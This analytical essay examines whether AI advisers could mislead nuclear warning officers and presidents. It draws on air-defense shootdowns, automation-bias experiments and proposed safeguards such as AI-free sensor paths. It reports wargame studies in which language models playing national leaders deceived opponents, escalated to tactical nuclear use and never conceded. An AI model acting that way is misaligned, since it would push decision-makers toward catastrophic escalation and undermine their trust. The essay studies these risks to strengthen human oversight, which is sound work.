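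AI's role in the strike is disputed. The military used AI on a large scale to select targets in Iran, and the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, helped it strike 1,000 targets on the first day. That does not establish that Maven proposed the school as a target or that a language model assessed it. An old entry on a target list could have led to the same strike without any AI, and a person using older tools could have missed the same note.

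AI may have contributed to the strike indirectly by increasing the number of targets. Planners could have prepared the list for a thousand strikes in a day well in advance, but a longer list still means more entries to check. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Keating, Palantir later changed the system so that it would re-examine the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. The change suggests that the earlier version did too little of this, but doesn't prove that this caused the strike.

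Ordinary database errors are a worrying risk in nuclear planning. An AI system that reorders nuclear targets as new intelligence arrives could make no mistakes in its ranking and still give bad advice because its database lists a building's former use. A president choosing between attack options would have almost no chance of noticing the error.

Minab can also support the case for more AI. Software that connected the separate systems might have found the note and shown it to a planner. That would depend on what the developers built it to look for, since a system designed to find targets may be less effective at finding reasons to remove them.

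### The values inside a recommendation

An AI system that proposes responses to an attack would influence the decision even if every fact it gave was right, because it would determine which options the president saw, in what order, and with what predicted consequences. Hays describes tools that might model how a crisis could escalate, simulate an adversary's reaction to each American move, and suggest options that people had overlooked. Well-designed tools could give the president more options to choose from, but a president with eight minutes to decide is likely to start with the one listed first.

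Ranking the options also requires a judgment about which mistake would be worse, and by how much. If the developers treat a mistaken launch as four times as bad as a failure to launch, the threshold for launching is 80 percent under the rule in the previous section. If they treat it as a hundred times as bad, the threshold is about 99 percent. Given a warning that is 91 percent likely to be true, a system with the first threshold would recommend launching, and one with the second would recommend waiting.

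Both systems would have assessed the evidence identically and differed only in a value judgment. That judgment belongs to the president, who might not know that the software contained one. Human advisers also bring their values to a recommendation, but a president usually knows something about their views and can ask a second adviser who disagrees.

A language model's developers may not have chosen its weights. The weights emerge from training, and people can discover them only by watching what the model does, which is the main reason to study simulated crises.

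In 2024, Rivera and colleagues published *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, an early study of this kind that Schneider helped write. They had language models run eight fictional countries for two simulated weeks, choosing from actions that ranged from diplomatic messages to nuclear attack. All five models escalated to some degree, often in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms and, on rare occasions, used nuclear weapons. The least restrained model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harmful behavior.

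Those models are now several generations old. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a similar experiment with stronger ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. They could choose from many actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and could announce one intention and act on another.

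The models reasoned about what their opponents believed and sometimes deceived them. In about 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, but all-out nuclear attack was rare. No model surrendered or made a real concession, even when losing. At most, they reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to back down.

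These results come from models playing leaders, not advisers. A player has to choose an action on every turn, and its output takes effect directly, whereas people can question an adviser's output, reject it or ask for something else. Each model in Payne's study played against another model, so the games do not show how it would respond to a human opponent. Because no lives were at stake, the models may have treated the exercise as a contest to win, as human players in wargames sometimes do.

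The simulations are better evidence of which options a model tends to consider. A model that never makes concessions when playing a leader might also leave them out when listing a president's options, or describe them less favorably. If it left them out, the president could reject every aggressive proposal and still be choosing from a list without the most peaceful options. This is only a hypothesis. Listing options is a different task from playing a leader, and a model asked for a balanced list might well provide one.

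Experimenters could test this directly by giving the same crisis to many teams of experienced officials, some with an AI adviser and some without, and varying what the adviser recommends. Comparing the teams' decisions would measure the influence of the advice, which a game between two models cannot do. Newer models would need separate testing, because developers have since replaced the three models Payne tested, and those three behaved quite differently from one another.

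### Faster advice, shorter deliberation

GPT-5.2, one of the models in Payne's games, was restrained when there was no fixed end but escalated much more sharply with a known deadline. Responding to a nuclear warning inherently involves a deadline, so testing an AI adviser without one could make it look more cautious than it would be in use.

The speed of AI advice could also affect how long people take to decide. AI can compare a signal with thousands of records in moments, which should leave more time for thinking if the organization protects that time. The conference could use it to question the assessment and wait for radar data. But commanders could instead come to expect a decision sooner because the assessment is ready sooner.

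AI cannot make some evidence arrive sooner, because a ground radar has to wait for the missile to rise above the horizon. An AI assessment that looks complete after two minutes could encourage people to decide before the most useful check is possible. Hays warns that speeding up the process with automation may bypass the sensors needed to confirm a first indication of attack. He adds that software could suggest a first strike before political leaders had time to consider one.

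The Nuclear Threat Initiative is concerned about a more gradual change, in which AI speeds up events until people need AI to keep pace. It asks what human control would mean at that point. A president might retain full authority to reject an AI assessment but have no practical way to form another.

Competition could push states in this direction. CNN reported that American officials feared falling behind an adversary that used AI. Schuler describes a strategy the Pentagon adopted in January 2026 to become an "AI-first" force, with AI supporting everything from campaign planning to the steps that lead to a strike. The strategy mainly concerns conventional war, where acting before the enemy can be an advantage. After a warning of nuclear attack, however, it is usually better to take nine minutes and decide correctly than to decide wrongly in four.

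### What AI could improve

The strongest case for AI in nuclear warning comes from the history of false alarms. Agahi suggests that AI could look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that indicate a malfunction, so that operators would recognize a faulty sensor before mistaking its output for an attack. It might also have helped with several of the Cold War alarms:

- Software that knew what normal messages looked like could have flagged the stray twos of June 1980 at once, and it would not have needed to be very sophisticated.
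- The position of the sun that probably caused the September 1983 alarm was predictable, so a system could have marked the satellite's data as doubtful beforehand.
- Software that searched launch notices for a match could have shown the Russian radar crew Norway's notice in January 1995.

In the first two cases, AI would have alerted officers to a defect in their own equipment. In the third, it would have given them a fact that another office already had. None of the cases required judging whether the other side wanted war. The officers could have checked each suggestion quickly by looking at the message, the position of the sun or the notice.

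These examples benefit from hindsight, because engineers learned from Petrov's alarm what to look for in the 1983 case. Conventional software could also have done most of this work. Unlike conventional software, machine learning might notice a pattern nobody had thought to write a rule for. But it would also flag some working sensors as faulty, and an officer who wrongly believed that a satellite was faulty could dismiss a real attack.

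AI could also give a president more time to decide. If it cut the warning team's assessment from three minutes to one, a president who would have had eight minutes would have ten. Two extra minutes could be valuable to someone trying to understand an attack in the middle of the night, provided that nobody made the deadline earlier in response. Better filtering would also mean fewer routine alarms for the officers, so they could give more attention to the doubtful ones.

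The size of these benefits depends partly on the available training data. Countries often launch missiles and space rockets, so a model can learn from many examples, and engineers can check its answers against known launches. But there are no examples of a nuclear missile attack on the United States, so a model that assesses whether a launch is the start of one must rely on exercises, simulations and theories about an enemy's plans, and nobody can check its success rate. AI advice therefore seems most promising for helping an officer decide whether a sensor is working or an object is a rocket, and least trustworthy for telling a president whether a launch is the start of an attack.

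## Does the air defense record carry over to nuclear command?

Much of the worry about AI advice in nuclear command draws on mistaken shootdowns by Patriot and Aegis crews. The comparison works only if automation helped cause those shootdowns and if a nuclear warning puts people in a similar position. Both are open to doubt. Crews have made much the same mistakes when software played little part, and a president who receives a missile warning has some advantages that a Patriot crew lacks.

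### An airliner over Tehran

At about 2 a.m. on January 8, 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defenses prepared for a counterattack. Just over four hours later, a missile crew of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard.

The crew operated a Tor-M1, a Russian-made short-range missile system that carries its own radar. According to Iran, the vehicle had moved 100 meters during the night, and afterward its direction readings were wrong by 105 degrees. The airliner was coming from the airport to the southeast, but on the display it would have seemed to come from the southwest, the direction of Iraq.

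A Revolutionary Guard general told reporters that the operator had ten seconds to decide. According to the timeline in the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*, which relies partly on Iran's own reports, the operator had considerably more time.

| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:12 | Flight 752 takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The operator classifies it as a threat |
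| 06:14:19 | The operator reports the target to a coordination center, but the message does not get through |
| 06:14:39 | The operator fires without permission |
| 06:15:09 | The operator fires a second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The aircraft crashes |

The operator had 43 seconds between classifying the aircraft and firing, and another 30 seconds before the second launch. Missile experts told the Canadian investigators that the operator could probably have stopped a missile in flight by cutting off its radar guidance.

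Automation seems to have played a small part. According to *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defense systems (Bode and Watts, 2021), the Tor-M1's automatic mode can reportedly fire eight seconds after identifying a target. The longer delay and the attempted call suggest that a person made this decision. The operator did rely on a false reading from the machine, but the error came from a misaligned instrument, not from software's judgment about the target. The aircraft's speed and climb did not fit an incoming cruise missile, and the misalignment should not have distorted either measurement, though it is unclear how well the display showed them.

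It is also unclear whether the crew could have identified the airliner electronically. Its transponder was working, but Russian IFF equipment may send queries on a different frequency band from the one civilian transponders answer. Iran did not give the Canadian investigators access to the unit's recorders. Iran's accident report blamed the operator and did not examine the rest of the military's conduct. The Government of Canada put more blame on the officials who kept the airspace open while missile crews near the airport were on high alert.

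The crew that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, was also working without outside help. Bode and Watts report that the crew's Buk missile launcher was operating away from the command vehicle and search radar that normally accompany it. The crew probably mistook the airliner for a Ukrainian military transport.

### Three fighters over Kuwait

On the morning of March 2, 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. In its first statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), US Central Command attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many people took to mean ground-launched missiles.

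Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) discussed how Patriot software might have failed to recognize the jets. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired three missiles at them, soon after Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relays that report and raises the question of why the pilot did not recognize the aircraft. A wrong code or a fault could have caused the IFF check to fail, but Western procedures normally require a pilot to identify an aircraft by sight if other methods fail. According to Newdick's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026), unconfirmed video suggests that the pilot was close enough to do so.

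The official cause remains unknown. In June, Binnie (2026) still described the single-pilot account as uncorroborated in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, and neither government appears to have published a finding since. The Iranian pilots claimed on state television that their low-level raid on an American base had confused the Kuwaitis, but they had an obvious interest in saying so.

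If the newspaper's account is right, the case has little to do with automated air defense. But it is too early to count it as an error made without machines, because a fighter's IFF could also have misled its pilot. The same caution applies to an American F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, 2026. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) quotes a preliminary finding that another American aircraft had targeted it.

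In April 1994, American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The pilots had flown past the helicopters to look at them and still mistook them for Iraqi ones, according to a review of the military's investigations by congressional auditors (GAO 1997). Seeing a target directly may help people reject a machine's wrong label, but people can also misidentify what they see.

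### Did automation cause the shootdowns?

Automation was a cause of the Navy F/A-18's loss in 2003. The battery would not have launched without the false missile track and a launcher that fired as soon as someone readied it. Automation also contributed to the Tornado's loss by classifying the jet as a missile. It is much harder to blame for the *Vincennes* shootdown, in which the ship's main system tracked the airliner correctly, or for the loss of Flight 752.

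In each case, the people who fired also expected an attack and had missing or misleading information about the aircraft's identity. Someone elsewhere often knew better, or had the data to find out, but could not reach them in time. Each of these problems can occur without automation, but automation can make it worse.

Bode and Watts would object to separating machine failures from human ones. They argue that governments blame "human error" because it is easier than questioning how they have divided the work between people and machines. Iran's treatment of the Tor operator supports this argument. But almost every modern shootdown involves people using radar and computers, so their explanation fits nearly any case, which makes it hard to test. They describe the 1983 destruction of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 as similar, although a Soviet fighter pilot shot it down.

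### The cases nobody counts

Even a complete list of shootdowns could not show whether automation makes them more likely. Investigators study disasters closely, but hardly anyone records the aircraft that a crew correctly left alone. The risk with automation, relative to the risk without it, is

relative risk = (odds that a shootdown involved automation) / (odds that an ordinary encounter did)

Suppose that eight of ten shootdowns of friendly and civilian aircraft involved heavy automation. If half of all encounters with such aircraft also did, a shootdown was four times as likely per encounter with heavy automation as without it. If 95 percent of encounters did, a shootdown was almost 80 percent less likely with it. The accidents alone cannot show which is true, and militaries do not publish the number of ordinary encounters. Even that number would not show whether automation changed the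 risk, because crews tend to switch on automatic modes when they expect missiles, which is when mistakes are most likely anyway.

Flight 752 shows how much the missing cases matter. Nine other flights had left the same airport that morning, four of them after the missile unit moved. FlightGlobal notes that nobody has said whether the unit detected those four. Iran says the unit was on standby until 06:07. If so, Flight 752 may have been the first departing airliner the operator had to judge with the faulty alignment, and the operator misjudged it. The Government of Canada found the standby claim hard to believe on a night of high alert. If the unit was active from the time it moved, the operator may have correctly ignored the four earlier airliners.

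Outsiders usually hear about averted errors by accident. They know about the Patriot battery that held its fire in April 2003 because a television reporter was traveling with its battalion. Because investigators were already examining the *Vincennes*, they learned that the frigate *Sides* had judged the Iranian airliner harmless.

Nuclear history has the opposite bias. No false alarm has led to a launch, and if one had, there might be few people left to study it. The United States did count some of its averted errors for a while, including the 147 conferences about possible threats and the four threat assessment conferences in the eighteen months to June 1980. If every alarm carried the same chance *p* of a mistaken launch, *n* alarms without one would rule out, at the usual 95 percent level, only values of *p* above the solution to

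(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The limit is about 2 percent for 147 alarms and about 53 percent for four. The real chance was surely far lower, because officers could see that the sensors showed no attack. But the reassurance comes from how they rejected the alarms, since four successes are too few to prove much. Comparing a collection of air defense disasters with a collection of nuclear near misses will also make nuclear officers look better than air defense crews, whether or not they are.

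### Comparing the two settings

The table compares air defense with nuclear command and gives the likely effect of each difference on over-reliance. These effects are judgments based on the accidents and experiments, because nobody has measured the same people in both settings.

| | Air defense | Nuclear warning and command | Over-reliance in the nuclear setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Seconds to a few minutes | About three minutes for the warning team, perhaps less than ten for the president | Less likely |
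| People involved | One crew, sometimes cut off | Several command posts, then a conference | Less likely if they have separate data |
| If nobody acts | Depends on the mode | No launch | Less likely to cause a launch, more likely to hide an attack |
| Who decides | Trained operators or a captain | Warning officers, then a president | More likely for the president |
| Feedback | Tests, exercises and some combat | Many false alarms but no real attack | More likely |
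| Cost of a missed attack | A battery, a ship or the place it defends | Possibly cities and much of the nuclear force | More likely for protective steps, unclear for a launch |
| Machine output | A label on a track | Possibly a written argument | More likely |

Extra time helps only if new evidence can arrive. The operator near Tehran waited 20 seconds for an answer to a message that had never reached the coordination center, and learned nothing in that time. A nuclear warning team can expect radar data within minutes of a satellite alert, so waiting is much more useful. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast would remove much of this advantage.

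Adding people helps if they have separate sources of information. A Tor-M1 usually carries a crew of three or four, and there is no sign that anyone in the vehicle questioned the target. They would have been looking at equipment with the same alignment error. The American command posts in 1980 had separate sensor data. If every participant in a future conference had read the same AI summary, their position would be closer to that of the Tor crew, because one error in the summary could mislead them all.

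The rule against launching without an order is harder to break in nuclear command than in air defense. The Tor operator had no authority to fire alone but was able to. An American warning officer cannot order a nuclear launch, and launch crews need authentication codes. These safeguards protect against commission errors below the president but do little about omission errors. If an AI system dismissed a real attack as clutter, following its advice would mean doing nothing, which requires no order.

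A president is used to overruling advisers, which may help, but has far less practice than a radar operator at reading sensor data. No president has faced this decision during a real attack. The captains of the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg* were also senior and experienced, and both depended on what their crews reported. Expertise with the equipment doesn't guarantee a correct decision either. The Tor operator may have trained others on the system, according to unconfirmed information obtained by the Government of Canada.

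Warning officers get better feedback than Patriot crews in one respect. They learn within half an hour that a missile warning was false, because nothing lands. An AI filter that removed most false alarms would leave them with less experience for judging difficult warnings. They might also check the filter less, and feedback about a real attack would come too late to use.

Fear of missing an attack affects missile crews and presidents differently. An enemy often strikes air defenses first, so a crew that doubts a real threat may be the first to die. A president may also be in danger, but submarines could still retaliate after an attack. Launching nuclear weapons by mistake would also be far worse than shooting down one aircraft. Israeli military personnel were most reluctant to rely on AI when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and a president might feel that reluctance more strongly.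 It would probably not extend to low-stakes protective steps such as alerting bombers.

The air defense record offers the least guidance about AI that gives advice in prose. Engineers can run recorded radar data through a classifier thousands of times and count its wrong labels. A language model's errors are harder to count, because its assessment may change with the wording of the question and it can produce a convincing argument for a false conclusion. Written advice can also include doubts and sources, which a symbol on a screen cannot. The closest air defense case may be the *Vincennes*, where the captain's adviser relied on a colleague's voice rather than the display. If people respond to a fluent AI adviser as they do to a trusted colleague, written advice will be harder to resist than a label.

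### Which lessons survive?

Bode and Watts offer the best foundation for the analogy, although their subject is autonomous weapons. After cataloguing 28 air defense systems, they conclude that people can keep the final decision while losing the ability to make it well. They argue that meaningful control requires operators to understand how the system works and where it is weak, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinize the machine's output. A president who hears an AI-written assessment by telephone could meet none of these conditions and still have sole authority to launch. Scharre and Depp call China's 2024 agreement with the United States on human control a valuable first step. By Bode and Watts's standard, it would be only a first step, because it keeps the decision with a human but does not address what that person can check.

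Podvig suspects that a polished AI assessment would be harder to dismiss than the random numbers of June 1980. A crisis would also weaken several of the protections in the table, because people would expect an attack, communications might fail, and a warning might concern a missile launched from a nearby submarine.

In nuclear warning, by contrast, people rejected the false alarms. Hart, Goldwater and Defense Secretary Brown took that record as a reason to trust the human safeguards. None of them was writing about AI, but their view is a serious objection to using Patriot as a guide. Patriot crews watched thousands of friendly flights for every missile, whereas few harmless events look like a large nuclear attack on two kinds of sensor. Patriot also had trouble with logic borrowed from Safeguard, which is a reason not to assume that what works in one setting will work in the other.

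The objection that the air defense record does not carry over to nuclear command is strongest for a decision to launch in peacetime, when officers have separate sensor data and time to wait. It is weaker for the earlier judgment of whether a track is a missile, which is much the same task in both settings. The objection also assumes that officers would still see direct sensor data, as they did in 1980, and not only an AI system's assessment.

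Some lessons apply even if automation caused few of the shootdowns. One is that a missing signal means little unless someone knows the channel is working. Missing IFF replies misled the crews that fired on the Tornado and on the *Gettysburg*'s own jets, and the Tor operator heard nothing from the coordination center because it had never received the message. A nuclear officer whose radar shows no missiles likewise needs to know whether the radar is working.

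Another, which the nuclear false alarms also support, is that a second opinion is worth much more when it comes with separate information.

It also matters whether a crew already expects an attack when a warning appears. The Iranian crew had spent the night waiting for American missiles, and the *Gettysburg*'s crew had been dealing with Houthi ones. A mistaken AI intelligence report could lead warning officers to expect an attack hours before a sensor failed.

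The accident rates do not carry over to nuclear command. Patriot's rate in 2003 depended on that war's mix of aircraft, missiles and rules of engagement, so it cannot predict how often a warning officer would accept a false alarm or how often a president would act on one.

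## Which safeguards worked, and which would suit AI advice?

After a Patriot battery shot down a Navy F/A-18 in April 2003, the Air Force forbade every Patriot unit to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defense. No Patriot fired again during the invasion, but the rule was risky because a short-range ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can ask for permission and get an answer. Hawley writes that the order in effect took Patriot "out of the fight", and luckily there were no more Iraqi missiles to stop.

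The rule prevented mistaken shots by preventing nearly all shots, and it was still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017. A milder rule, requiring permission only for shots at aircraft, would not have saved either of the jets lost in 2003, because both crews believed they were firing at missiles. A nuclear warning center could likewise avoid every error its AI might cause by ignoring the AI, but it would then miss any real sign of attack that only the AI had detected.

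### What the Army changed

The Army also replaced the practice of keeping launchers on standby, which had failed to protect the F/A-18. Hawley's Armed Forces Journal article describes a new control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, so an order to ready the launchers would no longer also give permission to fire. This probably would have prevented the F/A-18 accident, in which the tactical director did not mean to shoot. It would have done less to protect the British Tornado if, as seems likely, the crew that shot it down chose to fire.

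Instructors also included incidents like those of 2003 in training and taught crews how to query the system to confirm or reject its labels. The Army added more oversight to the chain of people who approve a shot. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system can be wrong.

The evidence on whether the reforms worked is discouraging. Hawley reports that errors like those of 2003 still occurred when the Army tested new Patriot software, particularly when operators met unexpected situations they had not trained for. He gives no error counts, so the reforms may still have made such mistakes rarer. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester, Michael Gilmore, concluded from one of these tests that Patriot operators needed more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

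Hawley's team and the Army's air defense school had built a course to show what better training would look like. It centered on deliberate practice, or repeated work on hard cases under expert instructors. The Armed Forces Journal article reports that a trial with soldiers from a working Patriot unit went well. Units then bought extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley's team considered more important. The length of training barely changed, and routine reassignment continued.

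The Army therefore adopted changes that left its personnel system alone, such as a consent button or a new drill, but mostly did not adopt those that would have disrupted it, such as keeping an operator in one post for several years. A nuclear warning center that adopts AI could easily make the same choice by adding a warning label to the display while leaving its officers' training and rotation unchanged.

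### What the Navy learned from the *Vincennes*

The Navy responded to the 1988 airliner shootdown with an unusually long research program, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which began in 1990. Its researchers studied how officers in a ship's combat information center judge ambiguous contacts, then designed displays and training to help them.

Jeffrey Morrison and colleagues (1998) describe the main display in *Implications of Decision-Making Research for Decision Support and Displays*. One panel plotted a contact's current and earlier positions by altitude and range, so an officer could see whether it was climbing or descending. On the *Vincennes*, the crew had to work this out from changing numbers. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the view that a contact was a threat, and the assumptions behind that view.

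Eight experienced Navy teams worked through simulated encounters in crowded coastal waters, with and without the new display added to their usual equipment. With the display, they spent less time asking each other to clarify the situation, recognized more of the critical contacts early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

This is good evidence that showing a track's history and the case against its label can help experts under pressure. It is weaker evidence that doing so would keep crews from shooting down airliners, because recognizing threats and defending against them are different from holding fire. Only eight teams took part. The display also organized evidence about an aircraft that the ship's radar was tracking correctly, so it would not by itself have revealed a missing input like the one on the *Gettysburg*.

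Another part of the program addressed the tendency to explain away evidence that does not fit. *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (1998), by Marvin Cohen, Jared Freeman and Bryan Thompson, describes training that taught naval officers to treat an assessment as a story and look for its gaps. In one exercise, officers had to imagine that an infallible crystal ball had shown their assessment to be wrong, then explain how that could be. Trained officers noticed more conflicting evidence and came up with more alternative explanations.

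An officer on the *Vincennes* who had been through this exercise might have asked what an airliner would look like on the display. But the exercise takes time, and the *Vincennes* crew had seven minutes to decide, during a gunfight. In nuclear warning, officers may benefit most from doing it beforehand, so that they already know several innocent explanations for each kind of alarm.

### What the Navy fixed after the *Gettysburg*

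More than thirty Navy warships had fought in the same sustained operations as the *Gettysburg*. The Navy spent over $55 million on corrections to the Aegis software and began 15 training initiatives under its surface warfare development center, according to TWZ.

Nobody outside the Navy can yet tell how well this worked. The two Aegis shootdowns were 36 years apart, so going without another will be weak evidence for a long time. The Navy could learn much sooner by comparing how often IFF replies are late, missing or attached to the wrong track before and after the software change.

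The training needs its own test, because the watch on the *Gettysburg* had not learned of IFF faults that other sailors had seen. Inspectors could disable an input during an exercise and check whether the next shift learns of it. If crews do not pass on such faults, better software will help only until another fault occurs.

### What experiments say about countermeasures

Experimenters have tried several ways to make people use machine advice more carefully. The results are mixed, and most come from students or from tasks with much lower stakes than missile warning.

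Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, whose earlier flight simulator experiment found heavy reliance on a faulty aid, studied the effect of accountability in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Students held accountable for something else, such as speed, did not show the same improvement.

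An officer who expects punishment for missing an attack, but none for endorsing a false alarm, has a reason to agree when a machine reports an attack. The Navy judged the *Gettysburg*'s captain on all the information available to him, and that standard encourages commanders to look for that information. But the Navy judged him only after the incident, and he may not have known at the time what information he was missing.

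**A second person.** *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), by the same researchers and B. Rosenblatt, compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid failed to announce and to follow its wrong instructions. Both crew members were watching the same screen with the same aid. This fits the *Vincennes*, where several people repeated one wrong report, and it suggests that requiring two people to agree is a weak safeguard unless they have different evidence.

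**Training people about automation bias.** In that experiment, this training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A person who knows the machine can be wrong may check an instruction before obeying it. But when the machine misses something, it gives no instruction, so nothing prompts the person to check.

**Practice with a machine that fails.** For *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. The half who saw wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than the others, but the experience did not fully protect them from following a wrong diagnosis. This is the closest experimental support for what the Army did with its Patriot crews, which had the same limit.

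**Judging before seeing the advice.** *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record their own reading of an X-ray before seeing an AI's agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. The extra step did not slow them down, but they found the AI less useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

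That result shows how a safeguard can reduce over-reliance without improving judgment. If officers accept 60 percent of true warnings and 10 percent of false ones, the odds that a warning is true are six times higher once they have accepted it. If a new procedure halves both rates, officers act on half as many false warnings but reject 70 percent of true ones instead of 40 percent, and acceptance still raises the odds only sixfold. A procedure that cut acceptance of false warnings to 5 percent and of true ones only to 55 percent would raise the odds elevenfold. Tests of a safeguard have to measure both rates, because a drop in reliance alone could just mean that officers now trust the warnings too little.

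In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos gave 199 people an AI adviser for decisions about food. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the advice did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. If a warning center lets its officers choose their display, they may therefore pick one that makes it easy to agree with the AI.

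One safeguard is to have the machine state how confident it is. In *Supporting Trust Calibration* (2006), John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested pilots in simulated icing conditions with an aid that recommended how to respond. Pilots who saw continually updated information about the aid's confidence had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse a response that was not working. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation* (2020), Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust an AI but did not make the joint decisions more accurate. Knowing that the machine is unsure about a case helps a person little if they cannot judge it either.

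A system's stated confidence also has to be accurate. Engineers can check an icing aid's confidence against thousands of flights, but they cannot check how often a warning rated "80 percent likely to be an attack" turns out to be a real attack.

**Explanations.** *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was correct. Explanations did not improve the joint accuracy of the person and the AI any more than a simple confidence score did. Explanations that cite a checkable source have done better than those that only argue for an answer.

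The more promising measures either gave people something to check or changed when they saw the advice. Warning people to be careful and having a second person watch the same screen helped less, although both are cheap and easy to require.

### Proposals for nuclear warning

The accidents, false alarms and experiments support several proposals to different degrees. Nobody has published a test of any of them with modern AI in a working nuclear warning center. The table separates what people have observed from what each proposal assumes.

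| Proposal | Evidence | Inference | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one sensor path free of AI | In 1979 and 1980, direct sensor data exposed false warnings | An AI error would be as easy to expose as a computer fault | A second display, and officers who can read it |
| Show disagreement and failed inputs | The Navy's evidence display helped expert teams; hidden faults misled the *Gettysburg* | Officers would notice a conflict between sensors in time | More clutter, and alarms about the equipment |
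| Carry sources and uncertainty up the chain | People relied less on wrong answers that came with sources | Senior leaders would use a short note on sources | Longer messages when minutes are few |
| Drill with false advice | Practice with wrong diagnoses made people check more | The effect would last through years without a real failure | Possible under-trust |
| Test officers and AI together | In experiments, the pair often did worse than the better of the two | Drills would reveal how they behave in an emergency | Hundreds of realistic trials |

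**An AI-free path.** The first proposal has the best historical support. It means that at least one route from sensor to officer should use only simple, well-understood processing, and that no AI system should be able to alter or suppress the information it carries. This does not require removing all software, since satellites have used automatic plume recognition for decades.

The route must also reach the people who judge the warning. In June 1980, bomber commanders had no direct view of the northern radars. However, a second path from the same satellite protects only against bad software, not against false readings from the sensor itself. In 1983, an AI-free display of the Soviet satellite's data would have shown the same false launches. Ideally, both the satellite and the radar would have direct paths.

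Officers who seldom need to read direct data may also lose the skill. Hawley notes that this is a significant problem for pilots who rely too much on automated flight controls. To keep its officers in practice, a warning center would have to schedule shifts or exercises without the AI and accept that the officers would be slower during them.

One officer could judge the direct data alone while another works with the AI, and the two could then compare conclusions. This combines two safeguards, judging before seeing the AI's advice and using separate evidence, and it avoids the weakness of the two-person crews in the experiment. The proposal is an inference, though, and it takes time. If the AI assessment is ready in ten seconds and the first officer needs forty, the center would have to hold the assessment back for thirty of the 180 seconds the team reportedly has.

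A blank radar display can mean three things: the radar has looked and found nothing, any missile would still be below its horizon, or the radar is broken. Only the first is evidence against an attack. The display should say in words which of these applies and show when the last good data arrived. When Petrov made his decision in 1983, any missiles would still have been below the Soviet radars' horizon. In the *Gettysburg* case, the ship's IFF was broken.

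This would be inexpensive compared with most military software. The difficulty is detecting when an input has failed. A broken link may trigger an alert, but on the *Gettysburg* some replies were merely old. The software would need to test inputs against known objects, such as a friendly aircraft whose position another system has confirmed. For nuclear warning, it could test radar inputs against the satellites and debris that the radars track every day.

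The mistaken report about the Chinese ship in 2026 reached commanders in a familiar format, with no sign that a chatbot had produced its main claim. A required AI label might have led someone to check sooner, but labels become less useful if every report carries one, and most intelligence reports soon may. Attaching the record that supports the central claim would help more, because readers could open it and an analyst who had to find it might discover that it doesn't exist.

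A president cannot read records during an attack conference, but the briefer could give a fixed set of facts before any conclusion, for example: "One satellite reports two launches. Radar cannot confirm for six minutes. An AI system produced the estimate of the target." These sentences take about ten seconds to say and convey uncertainty that a merged score would hide. The conferences already follow scripts, so adding these sentences would not require a new institution.

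**Drills.** Airport security software sometimes inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags, to keep screeners alert and measure what they miss. Putting fictional missiles on live nuclear warning screens would repeat the mistake of November 1979. Drills therefore need separate equipment, like the test center the Air Force built at Colorado Springs, even though officers will then know they are in an exercise.

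Good drills would also include both correct warnings and attacks that the AI wrongly dismisses. A crew that sees only false alarms in training could pass every test by rejecting every warning. Training about automation bias did not reduce omission errors in the experiment, so the dismissed attacks may be the most useful cases. They are also the hardest to write, because the exercise has to include signs of an attack that are missing from the AI's display.

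In his Armed Forces Journal article, Hawley proposes that the military analyze, test and budget for a system together with its crew and organization, because testing the hardware alone gives biased results. For AI advice, this means showing officers the system's actual errors and counting how many they accept.

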